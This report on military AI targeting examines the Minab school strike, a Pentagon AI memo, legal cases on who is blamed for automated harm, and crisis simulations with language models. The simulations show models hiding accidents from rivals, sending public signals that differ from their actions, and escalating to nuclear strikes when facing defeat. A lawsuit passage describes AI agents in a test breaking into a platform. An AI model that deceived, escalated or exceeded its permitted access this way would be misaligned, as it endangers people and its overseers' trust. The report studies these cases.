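The calculation leaves out targets that appear suddenly, such as a mobile missile launcher that will drive away in ten minutes. Adding reviewers helps less with these targets, because the steps for one target often have to happen in sequence. No public figures show how many of the 13,000 targets were like this.

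### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon has not released its investigation, but Bloomberg interviewed officials involved in it. Bloomberg's report, which the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), is the fullest account.

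There is strong evidence that the intelligence was out of date. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the main US targeting database still listed it as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 the school was walled off from the base and had separate entrances. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. In 2019, an American analyst noticed changes but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database.

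The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that targeting staff relied on satellite images about seven years old that didn't show the school. Images of that age should have shown the walls and the pitch, so the staff may have used older images or overlooked these features.

The claims about AI are less certain. Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why they expected this. The officials also said that work on target lists had taken minutes instead of hours. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and there was no evidence its software was at fault. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (The New Indian Express, 2026) points out that public reporting does not establish that an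 AI system independently decided to attack a school.

If the officials are right, staff in the Minab case assumed the record was sound because they saw no warning, which is the half of automation bias that the aircraft experiments did not test.

An outdated record can cause such a disaster without any AI. In 1999, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, after planners used maps and databases that did not show the embassy's new location. At Minab, a reviewer needed a recent picture, the 2019 note or a list of local schools to catch the error, and spending 30 minutes rereading the main database would not have helped.

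Staff cuts had also made such a check less likely. Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's own team from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine, though they weren't compulsory, and it isn't known whether one would have caught the mistake. The size of the cut suggests the teams once had up to about 200 people, several times the number needed for the half-hour reviews in the table, though many would have had other duties.

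The officials also blamed the administration's demand for an overwhelming first assault, which shortened the time for finalising targets. Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, so some of the time pressure did come from a rival. But the school was a fixed site, and the information needed to correct the record had existed for at least seven years. Leaving one doubtful building off the first day's list would probably have had little effect on the operation.

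A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

Several outlets have given similar accounts of Minab, but their reports are largely not independent, because most of their details about the Pentagon's investigation come from Bloomberg's interviews. The officials Bloomberg interviewed were in a position to know, but they may have had reasons to blame software or staff cuts. Palantir and the Pentagon have obvious reasons to deny blame. The satellite images are the only evidence in these accounts that outsiders can easily check.

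### The memo of January 2026

Seven weeks before the war, Hegseth signed an AI strategy memo for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. In it, he explicitly stated the kind of motive that the formal models assume.

Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future. He told commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which usually means how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend. He ordered that the latest models be ready for military use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers.

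Hegseth also told officials to remove "blockers", including obstacles in testing and certification, and to approach questions of risk as if the country were at war. A new board could waive any requirement not set by law. One of the memo's seven leading projects is to develop AI agents for tasks "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Officials must report monthly on how quickly the leading projects put systems into use. The unclassified memo has no matching measure of mistakes or civilian harm.

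Hegseth wrote as if the military was already ahead, telling it to "build on its lead" over its adversaries. This fits the AI race modelled by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader with a close rival has a reason to cut precautions. But he offered no evidence of how close the rivals were or what harm a month's delay would do. His judgement may be sensible for software that drafts routine documents, and the memo also applies it to software that selects targets, where it may be reckless.

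The memo mainly concerns the speed of adopting AI rather than the speed of deciding on a strike, but rapid adoption can affect strike decisions indirectly. It leaves less time for testing and training, so the person who later approves a target may know less about the software's weaknesses. Because the memo is meant to push a slow bureaucracy, its language may be stronger than its effects. Maven was already spreading through the military before Hegseth signed the memo, and nothing published connects the memo to the strike on Minab.

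The armed services have adopted the memo's approach. According to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*, the Navy's AI strategy repeats the judgement about imperfect alignment. The strategy's key measure is "Mean Time to Effect", the time between collecting new data and acting on it. An "AI War Council" would approve wartime changes to data-sharing and deployment rules in advance. The Navy also wants AI agents on warships that can work when communications are cut, which would make outside supervision difficult.

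Use of AI has grown quickly across the department. GenAI.mil, its general AI platform, went from 80,000 daily users in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026, though much of this use is for office work. The Army is testing AI in a new command system. A Central Command task force aims to get new technology into use in cycles of 60 days or less.

Suppliers have come under pressure too. The memo required new AI contracts to allow "any lawful use". Anthropic, whose Claude model US forces reportedly used in Maven, insisted on restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The administration barred it from government systems, and its rival OpenAI soon reached a deal with the Pentagon. OpenAI cites similar limits but relies on contractual and technical safeguards to enforce them.

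### The case for speed

Faster targeting can save lives by destroying a missile launcher before it fires. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reported that Iran's drone attacks fell by 83% and its ballistic missile attacks by 90% in about the first ten days of the war. It is hard to know how much AI contributed to this. Thousands of air strikes would have reduced the attacks anyway, and Iran may also have been saving its weapons.

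Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads the Air Force's special operations, said an AI tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*). A Navy program reportedly cut a submarine planning task from 160 hours to ten minutes. Faster planning of this kind does not obviously reduce human judgement, provided that planners use some of the time saved to examine the result.

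AI might also improve the checking. The War on the Rocks article proposes making it a permanent part of the targeting process, where it would test each recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic objections. AI could also find relevant precedents for a commander. The article argues that existing reviews can't keep up, so armed forces should redesign them instead of choosing between speed and oversight.

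Palantir built something similar after Minab, adding tools to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the tools had already caught some anomalies, but gave no figures.

Suppose that five of 1,000 targets are wrong, and that the software flags four of them along with 40 sound ones. Spending half an hour on each flagged target would take 22 hours, compared with 500 for the whole list. This would be a large improvement on a 20-second glance at each target. But one wrong target would remain among the 956 unflagged ones, and staff who trusted the software would have little reason to look for it.

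The software also has to draw on evidence from outside the main database. If it had compared the Minab record only with that database, it would have found nothing wrong. It could have caught the error by using recent images or the analyst's 2019 note. Connecting the two databases might have helped even without AI.

Hawkins's claim that AI screening gives analysts more time to verify targets holds only if commanders use the time saved to check each target more carefully rather than to strike more targets. The scale of the first day's strikes and the cuts to the civilian-harm teams suggest that much of the time went to striking more targets, though only internal records could show how much.

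### The missing logs

Software like Maven could record which evidence a reviewer opened, how long they spent on it and what they decided, and stock exchanges already keep comparable records. Neither the American nor the Israeli military has published such records for these wars. The public debate therefore relies on one officer's account of spending about 20 seconds on each target and on official assurances that people make the decisions.

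Review times would be informative, but the approval rate alone would not, because a 99% rate could mean that the software is excellent or that the reviewers aren't checking. Even frequent rejections would prove little, since a reviewer who rejected 5% of targets at random would look careful but catch only about 5% of the mistakes. A better test would be to include some targets known to be wrong in a training exercise, run at the pace of a real campaign, and count how many the reviewers stopped.

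Investigators can also learn from individual errors. After an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in 2021, a review reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed. The War on the Rocks article warns that such a reconstruction becomes impossible if nobody can trace how an AI system selected a target.

The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said the Minab report had been nearly complete for several months. In October, Pentagon leaders planned to withhold it until at least after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, but the Pentagon maintains the investigation is ongoing.

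## Legal and disciplinary records on who answers for the outcome

Without records of what reviewers saw and how long they looked, it is hard to know who should answer for a strike like the one on the school in Minab. Courts, regulators and armed forces have assigned responsibility in other cases, often with better evidence. The record is incomplete because most firms settle before trial and armed forces publish little about discipline, but it can be used to check two theories about what happens to blame when machines act.

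### Two theories of blame

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, started from the principle that people can fairly be blamed only for what they could control. They have control if they know the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives. The principle is easy to apply to an ordinary machine. The operator answers for what the machine does when it works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer answers for its faults.

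A machine that keeps learning after the sale doesn't fit this arrangement. Matthias imagined an office lift that adapts to the traffic in its building and one day makes an executive wait half an hour and miss an important meeting. Nobody was operating the lift, and the manufacturer could not have predicted the delay because the lift had changed its own settings. Matthias called this a responsibility gap, where harm has occurred but nobody had enough knowledge and control to deserve the blame.

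Matthias also noted that people can't supervise a machine that works too fast for them. But under his theory, speed alone does not create a responsibility gap. If a program is fixed, someone wrote its rules and could have tested them, however quickly the machine carries them out.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that blame for an accident often falls on the nearest operator, even one who had little control. She called such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

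One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank. That tank was full, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed "human error" in a front-page headline, though managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident.

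Elish also gave a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine whose faulty software gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. People blamed the manufacturer. By the time the public heard about the accidents, months of inquiries had already traced the fault. This suggests operators are most likely to be blamed when an accident becomes famous before anyone has investigated it. Elish was writing about public opinion, though, and expected it to influence the law but didn't show how often it does.

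### Who answered in six cases

If a case contains a responsibility gap, investigators should find nobody who could have prevented the harm, whereas in a moral crumple zone they should find that the operator was blamed even though other people had more control.

| Case | Who answered | Ground | What they could have known in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | The firm, with a $12 million penalty | Inadequate controls on its orders | For over a year, that its limits could not block orders |
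| Citigroup, 2022 | Companies in the group, with fines of over $90 million | Inadequate trading controls | For about nine years, that New York had a safeguard London lacked |
| Quoine v B2C2, over trades in 2017 | The exchange, Quoine | Breach of contract, for cancelling the trades | For six days, that its own pricing program had stopped working |
| Uber test car, 2018 | The safety driver, with three years' probation | Endangerment | For a few seconds, that a pedestrian was ahead |
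| USS Vincennes, 1988 | No individual, though the US government paid compensation | None, as the government did not accept liability | For up to about three minutes, that the aircraft was climbing |
| Patriot, 2003 | Nobody, as far as the public record shows | None | The crew had about a minute and few ways to check. The Army had years to improve training. |

None of these cases shows a clear responsibility gap, because in each one somebody had a realistic chance to prevent the harm. But most of them involved fixed programs, so they hardly test Matthias's argument about machines that learn.

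The Uber case comes closest to Elish's theory. The car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its software failed to recognise her, and Uber's system had disabled the automatic braking that came with the car. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Prosecutors later decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty in 2023. However, federal investigators concluded that the driver had been looking at a phone, so this was not a case of an attentive operator being failed by the machine. Uber had assigned one person to watch a system that rarely needed help, a task Bainbridge had warned that people do badly.

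### How the Market Access Rule deals with speed

The SEC adopted the Market Access Rule in November 2010. It applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange, whether they trade for themselves or for customers.

First, the broker's systems must block bad orders before they reach the exchange, including orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, have an unreasonable price or size, or look like duplicates. Suppose a firm has a $2 million limit, $1.5 million of shares and $400,000 of orders waiting to trade. If its software tries to send another $200,000 order, the total would reach $2.1 million, so the control rejects the order without anyone first having to work out what went wrong. The waiting orders matter because they could all trade within moments, and the SEC criticised Knight for leaving them out of its position limits.

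Second, the Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) requires the controls to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions, so a broker can't simply rely on a fast-trading customer to police itself. Third, the broker must review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

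The rule moves responsibility from the moment of action to the earlier design and testing. The SEC dated Knight's violation from July 2011, over a year before the router ran out of control, so Knight was breaking the rule on hundreds of days when nothing went wrong. Its compliance staff had concluded in 2011 that the firm met the requirements, but they had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

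The yearly certificate did less to make an individual answerable. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed a statement that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, when the statement should have certified that the controls themselves complied. The SEC found that this was an unintentional drafting error that the chief executive had not noticed. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements in a report that contained a similar error. The SEC charged only the firm, in what it described as its first case under the rule (SEC, 2013).

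Knight's penalty was less than 3% of its loss, so the loss was a much bigger punishment. The rule is still useful because a firm's own losses don't cover the harm to others. In 37 stocks, Knight made more than half of the trades while the price moved by over 10%, and some other investors got worse prices as a result.

### Citigroup and the 711 warnings

A preset limit works only if someone sets it sensibly. On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares, but typed 58 million into the field for units of a share index instead of the field for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order came to $444 billion. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader looked at a box that should have shown this value. But a data feed was down and the system used a price of −1, so the box showed −58 million, which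 looked close enough to what the trader expected.

A pop-up then displayed 711 warnings. Only the first 18 were visible without scrolling, and the trader could dismiss most of the warnings unread. One near the bottom was meant to flag orders over $100 million, but it showed only that the total was unavailable because market data was missing.

Other controls stopped more than half of the order. The rest went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares in under 14 minutes. An employee covering for an absent monitoring team did not pass on 284 alerts about oversized orders. The covering desk noticed prices falling and searched the news for a cause, without realising that their own bank was the cause. The trader found the mistake and cancelled the order. Another monitoring team sent an e-mail about it 20 minutes later.

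Citigroup described this as "an individual error that was identified and corrected within minutes", in a statement quoted in Insurance Journal's *Citi Fined by Swiss Exchange Regulator Over 2022 Fat-Finger Flash Crash* (2025). Elish would expect a company to describe it that way. But the regulators fined companies in the group, not the trader. The Prudential Regulation Authority noted that a hard limit on the order's total value would have stopped the whole order, and that Citigroup's New York desk already had one. It also found that the London company had been breaking the rules since April 2018. Regulators and internal auditors had repeatedly criticised its controls in those years.

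The German regulator fined Citigroup's German company €12.975 million. The company had outsourced its monitoring to London, but Markets Media's *German Regulator Fines Citi for Fat Finger Trades* (2024) reports that it remained responsible. Holding the outsourcing company responsible removes an easy way to create a responsibility gap on purpose, which is to divide a task among companies so that each can blame another.

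The Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA (2024) fined Citigroup a total of about $79 million, against a trading loss that Fortune (2024) put at $48 million. Including the German and Swiss fines, Citigroup paid nearly twice what it had lost. A firm that expects penalties on this scale has a stronger reason to fix its controls before an accident than one that expects a penalty like Knight's. The comparison is loose, because the cases come from different countries and Citigroup had ignored, or only partly acted on, years of warnings.

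### Whose knowledge counts when programs make a contract

When two programs trade with each other, a court may have to decide what their owners knew about a deal that neither owner saw happen. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) is a leading example.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and supplied most of its standing offers through its own program. On 13 April 2017, it changed some passwords but forgot to update that program, which stopped making new offers for trades between bitcoin and ether. By 19 April, few offers were left. The exchange's software wrongly calculated that two customers could no longer cover their loans, and it automatically bought ether for them at the best available price. The ether came from a trading firm, B2C2, whose program used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether when it had too little market data. That was about 250 times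 the market rate. The customers paid about 3,093 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because the customers had been mistaken about the price. Under Singapore law, that argument would usually succeed only if B2C2 had known about the mistake, but nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened.

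The majority of the court looked instead at what the programmer knew. B2C2's program was deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so its behaviour reflected its programmer's choices. The majority considered the programmer's knowledge from the writing of the program until the trade, because someone might learn of a problem later and let the program keep running to exploit it. It would have been enough for the programmer to know that only a mistaken person would ever accept the offer and to be trying to profit from that, even without foreseeing the exact mistake.

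B2C2's programmer had chosen the fallback price to keep the software running and had lowered it from a very high number to 50 bitcoin and then to 10. The court accepted that he had not planned to exploit anyone's mistake. The trades therefore stood, and Quoine had broken its promise that completed orders were irreversible.

Judge Jonathan Mance disagreed. He thought the law should not enforce a contract that both sides could recognise as a fundamental mistake and easily undo. B2C2's staff immediately realised that something had gone badly wrong when they saw the trades the next morning. Mance's approach would give people a chance to correct a machine after it acts, but they may have little time to do so. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's software had already made sales on nine other exchanges equal to nearly a third of the bitcoin involved. The majority's approach is harsher on victims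 of an error, but it gives exchanges a strong reason to test their systems and write clear rules for cancelling trades.

The reasoning is harder to apply to an AI that can respond differently to the same situation. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* raises the question of whose state of mind should count, since the programmer may never have chosen anything like the price the AI offers. The court's distinction between foreseeing a particular mistake and foreseeing a type of mistake may provide part of an answer.

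A pending American case may test a similar distinction. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over an attack that July, in which AI agents in one of the company's cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) reports the state's allegation that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The case tests Matthias's theory much better than Knight's router does, because nobody is known to have told the agents to attack the platform. If it is enough that OpenAI could have foreseen this kind of behaviour, a developer can be liable for actions that nobody could have predicted in detail. There may be a real gap in blame, though, if OpenAI could not have foreseen even the general kind of behaviour.

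Victims can be compensated even when nobody can be blamed. Matthias discussed moral and legal responsibility together, but lawmakers can separate them by making a company pay for harm its product causes, regardless of fault. This rule would give developers a reason to limit what their systems can do, although it might also discourage useful products.

### When armed forces judge themselves

The military cases in the table ended differently from the trading cases. The Navy punished nobody aboard the Vincennes. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci rejected a proposed letter of censure for one officer, and Captain Rogers later received a medal for his time in command. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without accepting legal liability.

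Some of the families had also sued the US government and companies involved in building the Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the case because American law bars claims over combat in wartime, and it also protected the manufacturers. The court therefore never examined whether a better altitude display might have saved the airliner. Trading regulators examine a system's design as well as its operator's conduct, but this decision largely prevented courts from doing the same for weapons used in war.

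The Army is not publicly known to have punished anyone for the Patriot shootdowns either. The crew that hit the British Tornado had followed its rules and training, so blaming those soldiers would have made them a moral crumple zone. The investigators instead recommended changes to equipment and procedures. That was fairer to the crew, but it meant nobody answered for giving soldiers so little training and information. The Navy did hold the captain of the Gettysburg responsible for shooting down an American jet in 2024.

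Neither theory describes what happened after the Vincennes and Patriot cases, in which people had some control and the authorities chose not to punish them. That choice is reasonable for crews, who may hide mistakes that others could learn from if they fear punishment. The argument is weaker for senior officials and manufacturers, who had years to act. In these few cases, whether anyone was punished seems to have depended more on whether an outside body could demand the evidence and impose a penalty than on how much time anyone had.

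### Why adding a person often fixes nothing

Lawmakers who worry about automated decisions often require a person to take part. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) notes that over 40 government policies in the United States require human oversight of algorithms or human involvement in their decisions. It calls the usual reasoning behind these requirements the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The trap is to assume that pairing a person with a machine combines their strengths, when the pairing also creates new failures, such as a rushed handover or a reviewer who trusts the machine too much.

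Citigroup already had a human in the loop, a trader who entered the order, received 711 warnings and clicked to proceed. Requiring another human approval would have helped little without a better screen or a second person who had time to look.

Crootof and colleagues argue that lawmakers should first decide why they want a person involved. A person might correct errors, take over when the machine fails, give reasons for a decision, protect the dignity of those it affects, slow the process down, or just be there to take responsibility. These roles need different powers and can conflict. Someone who slows a decision down is useful before an air strike on a fixed building but dangerous when a missile is 30 seconds away. Someone who is there only to take responsibility may have no power to change the outcome, in which case the law has created a moral crumple zone.

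They propose regulating the person and machine as one system, taking into account the technology, the people and the organisation around them. Their models include the rules for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. They don't say which decisions people should delegate. Their proposal is convincing for lasting arrangements like a control room, but hard to apply to software that changes every few weeks. Regulators would also have to do much more than they would under a one-line requirement for human approval.

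### Present rules on human control

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring, policing and critical infrastructure, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. For most uses of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

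Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum time for a review, and knowing about automation bias doesn't necessarily prevent it. Crootof and colleagues used the 2021 draft of the Act as an example of what to avoid. Nobody can yet judge how the final version works, because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act doesn't cover military systems.

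The main American policy on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive, updated in 2023. It asks for appropriate human judgement and requires realistic testing. Many autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Like the Market Access Rule, the directive places much of the responsibility before the moment of action. But it exempts several kinds of system from senior review, including supervised defences that protect crewed ships and bases from sudden or massed attacks, when a person has the least time to correct a mistake.

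Because the directive is a department policy rather than a law, the board that Hegseth created in January 2026 could in principle waive parts of it. The directive requires commanders to use these weapons with appropriate care but creates no penalty of its own for a bad design.

Governments have made their firmest promises of human control for nuclear weapons. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep people in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use them. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision itself. A month later, Congress made it American policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. The 2022 pledge is broader because it covers the information a leader receives, which matters greatly when a president has ten minutes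 to decide. But none of these commitments sets a minimum time for a decision or lets outsiders inspect the systems, and Russia joined neither the 2022 pledge nor the Biden-Xi agreement.

There is no comparable agreement on autonomous weapons in general. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft the text and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Under a nonbinding text, each government would probably investigate its own accidents, as the United States did after the Vincennes.

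## Crisis simulations with AI models as decision-makers

Governments that promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons can still let an AI model advise the person who decides. To find out how such a model might behave, researchers put large language models, the systems behind chatbots, in charge of imaginary countries and record their choices. Unlike most of the evidence so far, these simulations involve strategic choices, and one compared crises with and without a deadline.

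The first two studies appeared in 2024. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues had five models run countries in simulated conflicts. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated US–China crisis that offered no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted with the details of the scenario.

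### Payne's tournament

Payne (2026) ran 21 games for *AI Arms and Influence* between three models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games and each model played itself once, totaling 329 turns. The two sides resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, one with more nuclear weapons and the other with a larger army.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its rival's next move. It then chose a public signal of what it would do and a private action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved simultaneously. A rival saw the signal only on the next turn, along with the action, so it could judge how honest the player had been but had no warning of the current move.

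The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They saw only descriptions of the actions, but the program assigned each one a number, such as 100 for all-out conventional war, 450 for a limited nuclear strike, and 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The side whose action had the higher number generally gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game outright.

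Any action at a nuclear level, even a threat, had a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that raised it by one to three steps. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. Only the side that had the accident knew the move was unintended, and no model ever told its rival. Rivals tended to interpret accidents as deliberate aggression. Unlike NORAD's officers in 1979, they had no independent evidence to check.

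### How play changed with a deadline

Nine games were open-ended, although the models knew that play would stop after 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline of 12, 15 or 20 turns, at which point the side with more territory would win. The win–loss records below exclude the three games in which a model played itself.

| | Record, open-ended | Record, deadline | Average action, open-ended | Average action, deadline |
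|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 183 | 180 |

With deadlines, Claude's win rate fell from 100% to 33%, while GPT-5.2's rose from 0% to 75%. But only GPT-5.2's behaviour changed much. Claude was about as aggressive with deadlines as without them, and did worse mainly because GPT-5.2 had become a more dangerous opponent. Claude's record against GPT-5.2 went from 3–0 to 0–3, but its record against Gemini only went from 3–0 to 2–1.

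In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 usually held back even when its assessments showed it was losing. It reached the level of a limited nuclear strike in one of six open-ended games and in all eight deadline games.

Some of the change came in the last turns, when a model faced defeat. In one game, two countries were competing for mineral deposits, and whoever held more territory after turn 15 would get them all. GPT-5.2 was behind Claude on the last turn. It wrote that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". Claude had predicted another conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 ordered a limited nuclear strike and won.

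In a 12-turn game against GPT-5.2, Claude led by 3.98 points on turn 11. GPT-5.2 had not carried out an earlier threat, and Claude took this as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy major cities and won outright. In a 20-turn game against Gemini, GPT-5.2 chose tactical nuclear strikes on turn 19 and described them as limited to military targets, but an accident turned them into all-out nuclear war.

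Payne suggests that GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation for restraint, but leaves open whether it did so deliberately. A model that was simply cautious until caution meant losing would have behaved the same way.

### How often the models used nuclear weapons

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached the level of a limited nuclear strike, and in 16, at least one side reached the level of threatening an all-out nuclear attack. Three games reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it once, and accidents caused it twice after GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action. Claude threatened it but never chose it.

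In the first of these results, 95% is the share of games in which a model reached that level at least once, though headlines such as Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time* could suggest a share of all moves. Models chose such actions only 28 times before the final turns. Even if both sides had also done so on the final turn of every game, the total would be 70 of 658 moves, or about 11%.

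The count also includes two actions that are threats rather than strikes. Payne mentions three occasions when a model made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so fewer than 20 games may have included an actual strike. King's College London, Payne's university, described the models as "threatening" nuclear strikes in 95% of scenarios, which is a weaker claim than the paper makes.

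Eight of the 30 actions involved giving something up, from a symbolic concession to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them, even when it was losing badly. Models sometimes reduced the violence, but the most conciliatory move any of them made was to return forces to their pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times, or in about 7% of moves.

### A benchmark of single decisions

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tests models on one decision at a time instead of running a whole crisis. International-relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and 25 each about arms control, acquiring nuclear weapons, and stopping other countries from acquiring them. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and added sentences to some versions, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight American and Chinese models answered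 each prompt five times.

In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, a conventional attack, a nuclear threat or a nuclear attack. The benchmark has no correct answers. Its main measure is the share of responses that recommend a nuclear threat or attack, with each scenario weighted equally. This share ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Zhipu's GLM. Almost all of these were threats. Every model recommended a nuclear attack less than 2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

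Game length explains part of the difference from Payne's 95%, because a long game gives the players many chances to use a nuclear weapon. Payne's games averaged about 31 moves, counting both sides. If each move had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear attack, 47% of games would include at least one. The rest of the difference could come from the models, the scenarios or the way a crisis builds over many turns.

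Answers also varied between runs of the same prompt. All five runs gave the same answer for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though some of the differences between countries may reflect their actual nuclear policies.

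A model that showed restraint in one area did not necessarily show it in another. Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

Jensen and colleagues tested the effect of a threat to the country's survival, but not of a deadline. In some versions, they added a sentence saying that the country's survival was in danger and another raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. This increased GPT-5.2's rate of nuclear recommendations by 4.2 percentage points. Two other models also showed significant increases, of 4.1 and 8.3 points. These effects are much smaller than the change in GPT-5.2's play in the tournament, which suggests that alarming language alone may not explain that change. The comparison is limited, though, because giving one multiple-choice answer is very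 different from playing a game that lasts many turns.

### Whether the rules rewarded escalation

In Payne's tournament, escalating more than the opponent usually gained a side territory, and territory decided who won. A concession lost territory and gained nothing, because the scoring did not reward peace or penalize civilian deaths. The models could not see the scoring formula, but they could see how territory changed after each turn. Their refusal to concede is therefore weak evidence of how they would behave if concessions could end a crisis on acceptable terms.

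The prompts for two of the four deadline scenarios also invited nuclear use. In one, each side was told that success required "decisive nuclear action" before the enemy struck. In the other, the models were told that they had to consider all options when the alternative was national annihilation. All three cases of all-out nuclear war happened in these two scenarios. In the first, Gemini chose it on turn 4 of 15, and GPT-5.2 reached it by accident on turn 5. Because the deadline was still far away, these two cases are better evidence about the effect of warning of an imminent attack than about the effect of the deadline. The same prompt did not always lead to nuclear war. Claude began one game by returning its forces to their original positions because it doubted the intelligence, and it eventually won.

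The minerals scenario is better evidence because its prompt doesn't mention nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 won both of its deadline games in that scenario after escalating to at least the level of a limited nuclear strike. But Payne acknowledges that the open-ended games used different stories from the deadline games, which could explain part of the change.

An appendix mentions a closer comparison. In earlier rounds of the imminent-attack scenario, played without an enforced deadline, GPT-5.2 tended to de-escalate. Payne doesn't say how many such games there were, and they don't appear in the paper's list of open-ended scenarios.

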